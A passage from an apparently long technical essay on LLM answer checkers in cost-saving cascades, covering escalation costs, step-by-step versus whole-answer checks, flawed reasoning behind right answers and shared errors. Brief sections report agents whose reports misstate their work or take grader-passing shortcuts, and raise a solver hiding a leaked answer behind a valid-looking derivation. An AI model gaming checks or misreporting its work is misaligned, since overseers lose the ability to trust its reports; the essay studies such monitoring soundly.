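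A larger uncertainty is how much the checker reasons before it answers. The whole-answer check is meant to involve no reasoning, yet the paper also states that Gemini's reasoning mode was always on. On AIME, this check added at most a cent or two per 100 questions, which pays for 10 or 20 tokens per question, enough for a verdict but not for any reasoning. A customer whose checker reasons at length before writing "Pass" will pay for that reasoning.

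### When does a cascade save money?

Let S be the average cost of a solver's answer, C the cost of checking it, L the cost of an answer from the large model, and e the escalation rate. Every question incurs S and C, and a share e of them also incurs L:

cost per question = S + C + e × L

The cascade is cheaper than the large model alone as long as this is less than L, which means

e < 1 − (S + C) ÷ L

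The right-hand side is the break-even escalation rate. The table shows this rate for GSM8K, using costs per 100 questions of $0.004 for Qwen and $1.804 for Gemini. The first two check costs combine the AIME estimates with $0.06 for input, and the other two are hypothetical.

| What the checker writes | Cost of checking 100 answers | Break-even escalation rate | Total cost if 20% escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
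| One word | $0.07 | 96% | $0.43 |
| A label after each step | $0.36 | 80% | $0.72 |
| Reasoning half as long as a full answer | $0.90 | 50% | $1.26 |
| Reasoning as long as a full answer | $1.80 | none | $2.17 |

In the last row, the checker in effect solves the problem again to judge it. No escalation rate can save money in that case, and returning the large model's own answer would be cheaper.

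A careful checker can escalate so many questions that the pipeline saves little. In one test by Rajput and colleagues, a strong checker escalated 46% of hard maths questions, although the solver had got only 39% wrong. At that rate, the solver and the check together must cost less than 54% of a large-model answer for the pipeline to save anything. The half-length reasoning in the table would leave a saving of only 4%.

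The escalation rate has two parts. If the solver gets a share w of questions wrong, the checker misses a share m of those errors, and it raises false alarms on a share f of the right answers, then

e = w × (1 − m) + (1 − w) × f

With w = 15%, m = 30% and f = 5%, the checker escalates nearly 15% of questions: 10.5% are justified flags and about 4.3% are false alarms. Each false alarm costs as much as a justified flag but usually doesn't improve accuracy. A low bill is poor evidence of a good check, because raising m lowers the cost, and a check that passes everything costs the least.

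This cost model optimistically assumes that escalated questions cost the average amount, but the questions a small model fails tend to need long answers. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives an extreme example for a router, which picks one model per question in advance. Sending 2% of questions to a model that costs 25 times as much per token appears to cut the bill by a factor of 16.9. If those 2% also use 100 times as many tokens as the rest, the real factor is about 1.5. In a cascade, if escalated questions cost twice the average, the break-even rate for step labels in the table halves from 80% to 40%.

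### Why one call per step gets expensive

So far, the checker has labelled all the steps in one call. Separate calls raise C because of all the rereading. If the question and instructions take up p tokens and each of n steps takes up t tokens, one call for the whole solution reads p + nt tokens. With one call per step, call number k reads p + kt tokens, and the total is

np + t × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. The next table assumes 300 tokens for the question and instructions and 40 for each step. Its last column includes caching, a discount that model providers offer on text they have recently processed. I assume a cached token costs a tenth of the normal price, and I give the total in full-price tokens.

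| Steps | One call | One call per step | One call per step, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 2,100 | 660 |
| 10 | 700 | 5,200 | 1,150 |
| 50 | 2,300 | 66,000 | 8,670 |
| 100 | 4,300 | 232,000 | 27,070 |

Caching works only if each call begins with exactly the same text as the last one, so the new step has to come at the end. Caching lowers the price of rereading, but the amount of rereading grows just as fast. It doesn't lower the price of output. A checker that writes 100 tokens of reasoning about each of 50 steps produces 5,000 output tokens. At eight times the input price, these cost as much as 40,000 input tokens and make up most of the bill when caching is on.

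Stopping at the first wrong step can save more. If the error is at step 25 of 50, the checker reads 20,500 tokens instead of 66,000. But this saving applies only to solutions the checker flags. A sound solution still needs all 50 calls, and most solutions are sound in a cascade that works well.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared the two checks in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, using logs of failed tasks in which teams of AI agents had tried to answer questions that required web browsing and other tools. They asked GPT-4o to find the mistake that caused each failure. On logs from a hand-built system, some more than 100 steps long, giving the model the whole log at once used 17,106 tokens on average. Showing it one step at a time until it identified a mistake used 87,720, about five times as many. The step-by-step method named the right step in 7.9% of logs and the whole-log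 method in 4.4%, so both nearly always failed.

They also tried a binary search, in which the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on that half. The text halves each time, so the total read should be about twice the length of the log, and it was, at 34,659 tokens. Its accuracy was 6.9%. A binary search assumes there is a mistake, so it could locate an error after a log has been flagged, but it could not determine whether the log contains one.

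On short logs, checking each step uses only slightly more tokens than a single call. For the *Which Agent* logs from automatically generated systems, which have at most ten steps, *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) reports 5,833 tokens for a single call and 6,533 for one call per step. By the formula above, the gap at ten steps would be much larger without early stopping. The checker could usually stop early because every log contained a mistake, but it would have to check every step of sound work.

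Separate calls can also raise the escalation rate. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, and these mistakes are independent, it raises a false alarm on 18% of correct ten-step solutions and 64% of correct 50-step ones. Each false alarm then requires a full answer from the large model.

### Earlier comparisons

The worry about false alarms goes back at least to *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had Google's PaLM 2 write 2,186 reasoning traces on simple, mechanical tasks such as sorting words alphabetically and keeping track of swapped objects. Other models then looked for the first mistake in three ways. In the first, the model read the whole trace and gave a step number or "No" in a single call. In the second, it judged each step with a yes or no in a separate call. The third was the same as the second,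 except that the model wrote out some reasoning before each judgement.

GPT-4, the best model in the test, was right 39.8% of the time with a single call, 52.9% with a yes or no for each step, and 43.4% with written reasoning about each step. The effect of the written reasoning varied by task. It raised GPT-4's accuracy on swapped objects from 65% to 91%, but lowered it on logical deduction from 68% to 10%.

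The overall gain from separate calls comes partly from the test set. Tyen and colleagues chose mostly traces with wrong answers, 85% on most tasks, so a method that flags mistakes more often scores better. On traces without mistakes, accuracy fell considerably as the methods moved from one call to many. They suggested that this is because each call is another chance to flag a mistake. In a cascade whose solver is usually right, this tendency to flag more mistakes would do more harm.

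All three methods require the model to locate a mistake, so none of them is a whole-answer check. Tyen and colleagues did test whether the reported mistakes could be used to judge the final answer, counting any reported mistake as a prediction that the answer was wrong. Calling every answer wrong would have given a weighted F1 of 78, because most of the answers in the set were wrong. GPT-4 beat that score on two of the five tasks with a single call, and on four when it gave a yes or no for each step. The researchers concluded that looking for mistakes was probably a poor way to decide whether an answer is right. That was true of models from 2023, but current checkers are much stronger.

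*Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* (2024) did include a true whole-answer check. Daheim, Macina and colleagues wanted AI tutors to respond to the exact mistake a pupil had made, and had teachers mark the first error in about 1,000 solutions to GSM8K problems. Despite the title, the solutions came from language models simulating pupils. GPT-3.5 wrote the wrong solutions, and a model rephrased reference solutions to produce the right ones.

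The best prompted checker without a reference solution, Llama 3 70B, scored an F1 of 0.66 on judging whether the solution was correct and 0.56 on finding the first wrong step. These scores show that a checker often detected an error without locating it. They don't show that the whole-answer check was better, because judging the solution has two possible answers, while finding the first wrong step has one for each step plus "no error".

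Daheim and colleagues compared one call that names the wrong step with a separate call for each step, and did not find the advantage for separate calls that GPT-4 had shown a year earlier. Llama 3 scored 0.56 either way, and GPT-3.5 fell from 0.42 to 0.39 with separate calls. Only the weaker Llama 2 gained, from 0.17 to 0.36. The test set had roughly equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a checker benefited less from being quick to flag errors. Separate calls also did worse in the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues.

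A reference solution helped far more than the choice between one call and many. It raised Llama 3's F1 from 0.66 to 0.89 on the whole-answer check and from 0.56 to 0.70 on finding the wrong step. In a cascade, however, a reference solution usually has to come from the large model, and the cascade is meant to avoid having that model solve the problem.

### Newer tests on proofs and code

Recent comparisons use much harder problems, where step-by-step checking is more useful. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) uses 21 research-level proofs written by AI, of which experts had judged 11 valid and 10 flawed. A checker got credit for a flawed proof only if it also identified a faulty step. Averaged over three runs, GPT-5.4 judged 16 of the 21 correctly when it read the whole proof, and a related model, Codex 5.4, judged 15.3 correctly. When Sun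 split the proofs into sentences and had Codex judge each in turn, it judged 18 proofs correctly, catching 9 of the 10 flawed ones and accepting 9 of the 11 valid ones.

Sun also built a more elaborate checker that rewrites each step in full detail, lists every outside theorem the step relies on, and rechecks any suspected flaw. It also judged 18 proofs correctly, but its errors were different. It caught all 10 flawed proofs and wrongly rejected 3 valid ones, which is better than accepting flawed proofs when people will build on the results.

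These differences amount to two or three proofs, and another result in the same paper makes them less convincing. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly after reading each whole proof once, when the prompt told it to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps" instead of asking whether the proof was correct. Sun suspects that Gemini had seen online discussion of these proofs during training. Another possible explanation is that a strong model with a good prompt can do in one reading what took Codex many calls.

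Huang and colleagues combined the two checks by first having a model read the whole proof. If it finds no error, further calls focus on each half, then on each quarter. The proof fails as soon as any call finds an error, so an obvious mistake can be caught in one reading. On 1,000 graded olympiad solutions, using up to seven calls to GPT-5-mini per proof, this method flagged 82% of flawed proofs, compared with about 66% for a single reading. It also accepted fewer sound proofs, 85% instead of 92%.

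More calls of any kind would probably have caught more errors, so a fairer comparison is with repeated readings of the whole proof. On the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini 3 Pro wrote proofs, checked them and revised them until they passed. With 12 whole-proof readings per check, it earned 17 of 42 points and used the equivalent of 1.31 million output tokens, counting input. With the narrowing method, it earned 22 points and used 985,000. Four of the five extra points came from one problem, but the lower token use makes sense because the method reads closely only the proofs that have already passed a quick reading.

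Checking only some of the steps is another way to keep the cost down. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SWE-VERIFIER* on agents that fix bugs in real software. Their checker chooses between possible next actions instead of flagging errors, and it isn't stronger than the agent. The table gives results for MiniMax-M2.7 on 500 tasks, with costs relative to running the agent unchecked.

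| What the checker compares | Tasks solved | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Three complete attempts | 75.9% | 3.50 |
| Three options at every step, judged by MiniMax itself | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Three options at every step, judged by a small model | 76.4% | 2.26 |
| Several options at 3.4% of steps, chosen and judged by a trained small model | 77.2% | 1.09 |

The small trained model scores each action the agent proposes, and only a low score triggers a request for alternatives. The gains in tasks solved are about as large as the variation between runs, so the cost results are more reliable, though Zou and colleagues count the small model as free because they ran it themselves. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, choosing among three complete attempts and the selective method both solved 74.3% of tasks, but the first cost 4.19 times as much as no checking and the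 selective method cost 1.13 times as much.

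## Which errors does each check catch, and which do both miss?

A check can catch only errors that show up in what the checker reads. Answer-key comparison looks only at the final answer, so it catches only errors that change that answer. Step-by-step and whole-answer checkers both get the full solution, so in principle a whole-answer checker can catch any error that a step-by-step checker can. But a step-by-step checker has to label every line up to the first bad one, while a whole-answer checker can skim the middle if the ending looks right.

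The table applies this to eight kinds of error. It follows from how the checks work, and experiments have tested only parts of it.

| Error | Answer-key comparison | Whole-answer check | Step-by-step check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | Only if the answer changes | Can catch it, but may skim past it | Well suited |
| Misread question | Usually, because the answer changes | Well suited if the checker works out its own answer | Misses it if the checker only asks whether each step follows from the last |
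| Invented fact | Only if the answer changes | Only if the checker knows or looks up the fact | The same |
| Leap of logic | Only if the conclusion is false | May accept a plausible conclusion | Well suited |
| Errors that cancel out | Never | Can catch them | Should stop at the first |
| Lucky guess | Never | Can catch it | Can catch it if the guess appears as a step |
| Missing case or premise | Only if the answer changes | Can catch it, but often doesn't | May have no step to flag |
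| Error repaired later | Passes the answer | Can take the repair into account | Flags it unless told to read on |

A solver can misread the question and still reason correctly from there. Suppose the solver of the pens problem takes "sells 24" to mean that 24 pens remain, and answers 4 bags. The arithmetic is correct and each step follows from the one before, so the checker has to compare the first steps with the question to catch the error.

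Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, gives an example of errors that cancel out. A model asked for 15% of 80 multiplies 80 by 0.2 and gets 12, which is the right answer. Advani points out that the 0.2 should be 0.15. But 80 × 0.2 is 16, so the multiplication is wrong too.

A single error can still lead to the right answer by luck. In an example from *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a model asked for the area of a circle of radius 2 uses the circumference formula, 2πr, and gets 4π. The correct formula, πr², also gives 4π, but only because the radius is 2. With a radius of 3, the two formulas give 6π and 9π.

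Different rows of the table matter most for different solvers and tasks. Advani sorted 1,000 flawed steps from small models on fairly easy questions, and about 60% of the errors made without extra help were wrong arithmetic, numbers or use of facts. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that on competition maths, logical fallacies made up 60% of the main errors and guesses 34%. A program that redoes the arithmetic would help a lot with the errors Advani sorted, but very little with those on competition maths.

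### How often do right answers rest on flawed reasoning?

Guo and colleagues had two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, solve competition problems. Graduate students with competition experience then graded the working, with three rounds of review. The models correctly answered 117 of the 146 problems that had a final answer, but the graders judged the reasoning sound in only 58 of those, about half. They found flawed reasoning behind all 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

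A solver can often get the right answer to an olympiad question without proving it, by trying a few small cases and spotting a pattern. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an earlier manual analysis of 455 olympiad problems. When the final answer was right, the full solution was correct 14.3% of the time for OpenAI's o3-mini, 12.5% for o1 and never for DeepSeek-R1. All these solvers date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

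Wang and colleagues report a lower rate for college-level science, maths and engineering. Their 18 experts found a right answer with a flawed derivation in 17% of all responses, so the share among right answers is higher. The benchmark contains only responses on which an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave mixed verdicts when it judged them eight times, and the 17% appears to describe this unusual set.

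*GRACE* (2026), which tests reasoning about supplied documents, reports that 49.5% of traces with at least one step unfaithful to the document still reach the right answer. The share of right answers that have flawed traces is a different figure, and it could be very small.

### Is it really more than half for small models?

The highest rate outside olympiad maths comes from Advani, who reports that 50–69% of right answers from small models contain "fundamentally flawed reasoning". Advani collected 10,734 reasoning traces from three models with seven or eight billion parameters, using questions from GSM8K, HotpotQA (where answers combine facts from several articles) and ARC (school science questions). The models received an ordinary prompt or one of three variations, such as an instruction to verify each step.

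Three language models then scored every step as 1 (correct), 0.5 (partly flawed) or 0 (wrong), and each step received the majority score. Advani calls a trace flawed if its average step score is below 0.8. The table shows the share of correct answers whose traces were flawed by this rule.

| Questions | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 45.8% | 47.0% | 61.4% |
| GSM8K | 44.3% | 59.2% | 62.7% |
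| HotpotQA | 60.5% | 59.4% | 83.8% |
| Average | 50.2% | 55.2% | 69.3% |

Averaging makes the verdict depend on the length of the solution. One wrong step in four gives an average of 0.75, which counts as flawed, but one wrong step in five gives exactly 0.8, which doesn't. The next table shows the longest solution with only one wrong step that would still count as flawed at each of three thresholds.

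| Flaw | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One partly flawed step | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps |
| One wrong step | 3 steps | 4 steps | 9 steps |
| Two wrong steps | 6 steps | 9 steps | 19 steps |

The threshold therefore matters a lot for solutions of ordinary length. Advani tried values from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between catching flaws and avoiding false alarms, but doesn't report the rates at the other values. If any flaw were enough to fail a solution, as in Pandit's strict rule, the same labels would give a rate at least as high as the published one. The rate could be lower if only entirely wrong steps counted.

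The judges, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, are a bigger concern. All three are now old. On 500 steps, their agreement was 0.657, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They mostly agreed with one another, but they could still have been wrong. Small error rates also add up across steps. If the judges wrongly and independently scored 10% of correct steps as 0, 34% of fully correct four-step solutions would count as flawed. With a 5% error rate, 19% would.

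Two earlier results also suggest that a rate above half is too high for grade-school maths. Uesato's human raters found reasoning errors in 11.4% and 19.8% of the right answers from two older models on the same kind of problem. In Ling's cascade, which used a smaller Qwen model on GSM8K, the whole step-by-step pipeline cost as much as having Gemini answer about 28% of the questions at average cost, so Gemini probably flagged far fewer than half of the right answers. The more likely explanation is that Advani's judges were too strict, though Gemini could have missed many flaws. The rates for HotpotQA are harder to assess, because small models do invent facts and the judges may not have known the facts either.

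### Do checkers notice a flawed route to a right answer?

PRIME tests this directly with a mix of two checks. The checker receives the question, the full response and the correct final answer, then judges the result and the working separately. Wang and colleagues count a response as correct only if both the result and the working are correct. The table shows how often several checkers judged the result and the full response correctly and, where the paper reports it, how many of the lucky guesses they caught.

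| Checker | Result | Full response | Lucky guesses caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 88.7% | 73.3% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.8% | 77.3% | 29.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 89.0% | 79.7% | 36.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.0% | 81.6% | 45.9% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 90.2% | 88.1% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 91.5% | 88.6% | – |

The checkers judge final answers almost equally well, but they differ widely in how well they judge the reasoning. CompassVerifier, a model trained to compare final answers with an answer key, accepts nearly every lucky guess. For the strongest checkers, accuracy falls by only two or three points when they judge the reasoning as well as the answer.

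The low catch rates partly reflect the test's design. Wang and colleagues selected responses on which GPT-OSS-120B was inconsistent, so you would expect that model to score near one half. They also instructed the checker to presume that the working is correct unless it finds a fundamental error.

Guo and colleagues compared whole-answer checks with step-by-step checks, and also tested whether it helps to tell the checker what to look for. Their list of errors included guessing, circular reasoning, mishandled inequalities and logical fallacies. They left calculation errors out of the list for the step-by-step check, reasoning that a program can often handle them. The scores below are F1, with a flawed solution as the positive case.

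| Checker | Whole answer | Whole answer, with error list | Steps | Steps, with error list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9 | 66.7 | 57.6 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8 | 77.1 | 71.6 | 82.6 |
| o1-mini | 60.8 | 65.2 | 68.6 | 71.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 83.4 |

For three of the four checkers, the list of likely errors helped more than judging each step separately. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, judging steps separately made the result slightly worse on its own and added only 0.6 points when combined with the list. Many of these results are poor in absolute terms, since flagging every solution to the 146 problems with a final answer would score about 75. Still, adding the list to a prompt costs almost nothing, so it's worth trying before paying for a call per step.

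### Missing premises and missing cases

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested which kinds of error readers notice when one is inserted into an otherwise sound explanation. The explanations defended moral judgements about 400 scenarios, each made up of an image and a short text. The errors were omissions of an important premise or step, contradictions between two claims, and invented details that weren't in the scenario. Each of 800 people read one explanation and said whether it contained an error. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did the same task.

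| Inserted error | Share of people who flagged an error | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | – |
| Omission | 39.4% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% |
| Invention | 66.3% | 50–88% |

Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions or inventions, which appear in the text, because the reader has to work out what should have been there. In a repeat test with five calls per explanation, models identified every contradiction and 95.6% of inventions, but only 28.4% of omissions. They missed most omissions in all five calls, so repeating the question would not have helped much.

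Changing the prompt helped the checker catch omissions. It caught 31% of them with a generic prompt and 79% with a prompt that described the types of error, and in both cases it wrongly flagged 20% of sound explanations. With a prompt aimed specifically at omissions, it caught 90% but wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations. The prompt describing all the error types had the best balanced accuracy, about 0.80, compared with 0.70 for the omission prompt and 0.56 for the generic one.

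These errors were inserted into moral arguments, and readers may have considered some of the missing premises too obvious to mention. But omissions also occur naturally. GPT-5.2 classified the errors in the six models' own explanations and found omissions in roughly 56–68% of them, more than any other type of error.

All of these were whole-answer checks. Step labels should help with one kind of omission, a skipped inference, because the next step then doesn't follow from the previous ones. They help less with a missing case, such as the forgotten zero in Pandit's grading guide, because the solution has no step for it. A checker is more likely to catch a missing case if it first lists the cases the question requires and then looks for each one in the solution.

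### Agents that act

When a model sends emails or edits files, its written response is only part of the evidence. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that had to track a user's spending and update a savings report. The assistant replied that it had updated the report. The saved report gave the total for Amazon as $1,147, but the account data it had retrieved showed $1,832.48. The reply has no visible error, and the number in the report is plausible. To find the mistake, a judge has to compare the report with the record of the assistant's actions, which includes the data it retrieved.

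Sanayei and colleagues tested several judges on 637 pairs of runs, each pairing a run that had an inserted fault with a matching run that didn't. The faults included invented claims, shortcuts that pass the grader's check without doing the task, and failures in the software environment. All the judges in the table used the same underlying model, GPT-5.6 Sol. "Final state" means the files and data after the run.

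| Judge | Evidence besides the reply | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | None | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric | Action record | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf | Final state | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf | Final state and action record | 74% | 7% |
| Sauron | Final state and action record | 97% | 2% |

Without the action record, Autorubric flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones, and Gandalf did little better than chance. The record made both far more useful, but they still failed on faults where the record and the final state disagree, such as a silent write failure, in which the agent's action leaves the stored data unchanged. On such faults, both judges flagged slightly more clean runs than faulty ones even with the record. Gandalf could also have inspected the stored data, so access to both kinds of evidence was not enough.

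Sauron, Sanayei and colleagues' system, flagged every silent write failure and none of the clean runs paired with them. One model searches the action record and the final state, proposes specific claims, and cites where to find the evidence for each. A separate check compares each claim with its cited source, and the system accepts a verdict only if verified claims support it. In a smaller test, most of the benefit came from examining the right evidence. Removing the action record lowered F1 by 0.15, while removing the separate check lowered it by 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%.

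The faults were artificial, and all the runs came from one agent doing personal-assistant tasks. But the limitation applies more widely, because marking every sentence of an agent's explanation as correct doesn't establish that the agent did what it described.

### When the trace isn't how the model got its answer

Even a perfect reading of the trace may not show how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used three methods to find when a model's final answer becomes predictable. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the answer from the network's internal activity while it was writing. They cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately. They also had another model judge from the text alone whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

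On MMLU questions, many of which test recall, the probes could predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B long before the text revealed them. Much of the reasoning came after the answer was effectively settled. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes' accuracy rose along with the text reader's, especially for DeepSeek-R1. This suggests that the written reasoning helped the models reach their answers.

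*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models by removing steps from their reasoning and checking whether the answer changed. For OpenAI's o4-mini, removing a step changed the answer 74–88% of the time on five of six tasks. For most general-purpose models, removing a step rarely changed the answer, and the paper calls such reasoning "decorative". An unchanged answer is weak evidence on its own that the reasoning was decorative, because the model may have redone the missing step.

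This problem is less serious for a cascade than for oversight. In a cascade, valid steps that lead to the answer justify it, however the network found it. The working 60, 36, 6 proves that the shop needs 6 bags even if the model recognised the problem and wrote the steps afterwards. The concern for oversight is that a solver could take its answer from a leaked answer sheet and then write a valid derivation. Both checks would pass it, and neither could reveal the leak.

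### Mistakes that solver and checker share

If the checker is wrong about the same thing as the solver, it will pass the error whether it checks each step or judges the whole answer. Such shared mistakes are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

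Suppose the solver in a cascade gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, and the checker would also get 10 of those 30 wrong. If the checker accepts any answer that matches its own, and the two give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong, it accepts 6 wrong answers. It then misses 20% of the solver's errors, even if it never misreads a step. A stronger checker makes fewer mistakes, so it can share fewer with the solver.

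The choice of checker also matters. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models as solvers and checkers and found that checking helped less when the two were more alike. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, found that all six checkers were more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models, even after controlling for how lenient each checker was in general.

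Choosing a different company's model is not always enough to avoid shared errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly judges' errors correlate when they choose the better of two responses. The correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies, 0.40 between three Gemini models, and 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. These are correlations between judges, not between a solver and its checker, but they suggest that a cheap solver and a strong checker will share fewer mistakes than two leading models. If so, shared mistakes are a smaller problem in cascades than when the best models oversee one another.

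Adding more checkers doesn't reliably solve the problem. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Evidence from outside the models does help. An answer key catches a shared mistake if it changes the answer, and a program or a source document can show whether individual steps are right. When Advani gave the small solvers the relevant passages, their reasoning scores rose, most on HotpotQA. Asking them to critique or verify their own work lowered the scores in 78% of the conditions tested.

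### When a flaw does no harm

If only the final answer matters, there is a good argument for leaving many flaws alone. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped how the steps depend on one another in 1,260 traces from five models to trace what happened to each error. In the reasoning models, 79.6% of wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach. Another 6.0% contributed to a right answer, and only 14.4% led to a wrong one. A language model judged which steps were wrong, so the exact shares are uncertain. In the physics test by Yeadon and colleagues, only two of the 24 flawed solutions with right answers had a substantive failure in the main argument.

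In a cascade, flagging flawed reasoning behind a correct answer only adds cost. If a solver gets 85 of 100 questions right and 15% of those right answers contain a flaw, a checker that catches every flaw will escalate about 13 extra questions whose answers were already correct.

The argument is weaker when someone will reuse the method. The solver's wrong subtraction gives the right number of bags when each holds six pens, but with two pens per bag it gives 17 instead of 18. The argument is weaker still when training rewards right answers, because the model then learns from its lucky guesses. Wang and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-parameter model twice, once rewarding all right answers and once rewarding only those with sound working. The stricter rewards raised its average score across seven tests from 43.2% to 47.1%, and its score on AIME 2024 from 28.9% to 37.1%. However, they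 lowered its score on SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions, from 41.3% to 31.6%.

Lee and colleagues suggest tracking how each error affects later steps. A checker could then report both the first wrong step and whether the final answer depends on it. A cascade could ignore a flaw in an abandoned attempt, and an auditor could still see it in the report.

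## Does the final answer help or mislead a model that checks the steps?

A checker in a cascade sees the solver's final answer but has no answer key to compare it with, whereas checkers in published tests often have one. *AgentV-RL* (2026), a paper on training models to judge solutions, includes a baseline prompt that instructs the checker to use the expected answer to "find any erroneous step". The checking prompt by Wu and colleagues can include a reference solution, but instructs the checker to treat it as a guide, not an absolute standard. If a key makes a checker look better at evaluating reasoning than it is, scores from such tests won't carry over to questions without a key.

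In their physics study, Yeadon and colleagues measure this effect by varying what the checkers know about the correct answer while keeping the solutions the same.

### How the test worked

Yeadon and colleagues started with the 228 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They kept text-only questions with one exact answer and removed those that only required recalling a fact. After a pilot and further exclusions, 79 remained. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved every question in numbered steps, producing the 237 solutions counted earlier. Nobody planted errors, so the mistakes are ones that strong models make. Of the solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but flawed reasoning.

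The final answer and the first wrong step had separate labels. A step counted as wrong if it contained any false claim, even one that was irrelevant or that the solver later corrected. A plausible claim without a proof did not count as wrong, which is more lenient than Pandit's rule for olympiad proofs. In an example from the instructions, the first wrong step is step 2, where a body is released from height 2R instead of the given R, even though a separate mistake in step 7 determines the numerical answer.

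Eight checkers read each solution in one call, said whether it contained an error and, if so, named the first wrong step. They did this under four conditions:

- with no key;
- with the correct answer, described as unverified;
- with the correct answer, described as known to be correct, and a warning that a right answer can follow a false step;
- with no key at first, then with the trusted key and a chance to revise the verdict.

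For 14 questions the official key was wrong, and the checkers received a corrected one.

### What did a trusted key improve?

The table gives averages over the eight checkers.

| | No key | Unverified answer | Trusted key | Trusted key after a first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.712 | 0.796 | 0.783 |
| Share of flawed solutions flagged | 0.619 | – | 0.836 | 0.861 |
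| Share of sound solutions passed | 0.655 | – | 0.757 | 0.705 |
| First wrong step named exactly | 0.261 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.418 |

The trusted key made the checkers much better at telling flawed solutions from sound ones. It helped them less with locating the error, and even with the key they named the right step in fewer than half of the flawed solutions they flagged.

Comparing only the final answer with the answer key would have scored higher than the average checker. This method flags 83 of the 107 flawed solutions (77.6%) and passes all 130 sound ones, so its balanced accuracy is (0.776 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.888, although it can never identify which step is wrong. A checker that makes the same comparison can therefore raise its score substantially without getting any better at checking the steps.

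The results for the two kinds of flawed solution suggest that the checkers did that. On solutions with wrong answers, the key raised recall by 29.9 percentage points, from roughly 65% to 95%. On flawed solutions with right answers, recall fell from about 52% to 44%. The 95% interval for that change runs from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0 points, so the decline may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a gain.

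Giving checkers the answer key also hid most of the difference between weak and strong ones. Qwen3-32B barely beat chance without the key, with a balanced accuracy of 0.528, while Fable 5 reached 0.844. When both had the key, Qwen3-32B flagged 96.2% of the solutions with wrong answers and Fable 5 flagged 98.8%.

Checkers that had already given a verdict followed a similar pattern when they revised it. After seeing the answer key, they flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions they had previously passed, but only 18.0% of the flawed right-answer ones. They also withdrew flags more often than in Yeadon and colleagues' control, where checkers reconsidered without seeing a key. The withdrawal rate was 41 percentage points higher on sound solutions, where the flags were false alarms, and 19 points higher on flawed solutions with right answers, where the flags were correct.

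With the trusted key, the checkers missed fewer of the flawed solutions (16.5%, down from 38.3%), but they also flagged more of them too late, after the first wrong step (34.7%, up from 20.9%). Perhaps they worked backwards from the wrong answer and stopped at a later step that depended on the original mistake, though the experiment can't confirm this.

### What happens when the key is wrong?

Solutions with right answers may differ in other ways from those with wrong answers, so comparing the two groups can't prove that the answer key caused the difference. Yeadon and colleagues therefore kept each solution fixed and changed only the answer labelled as correct in the prompt. They tested seven of the checkers this way.

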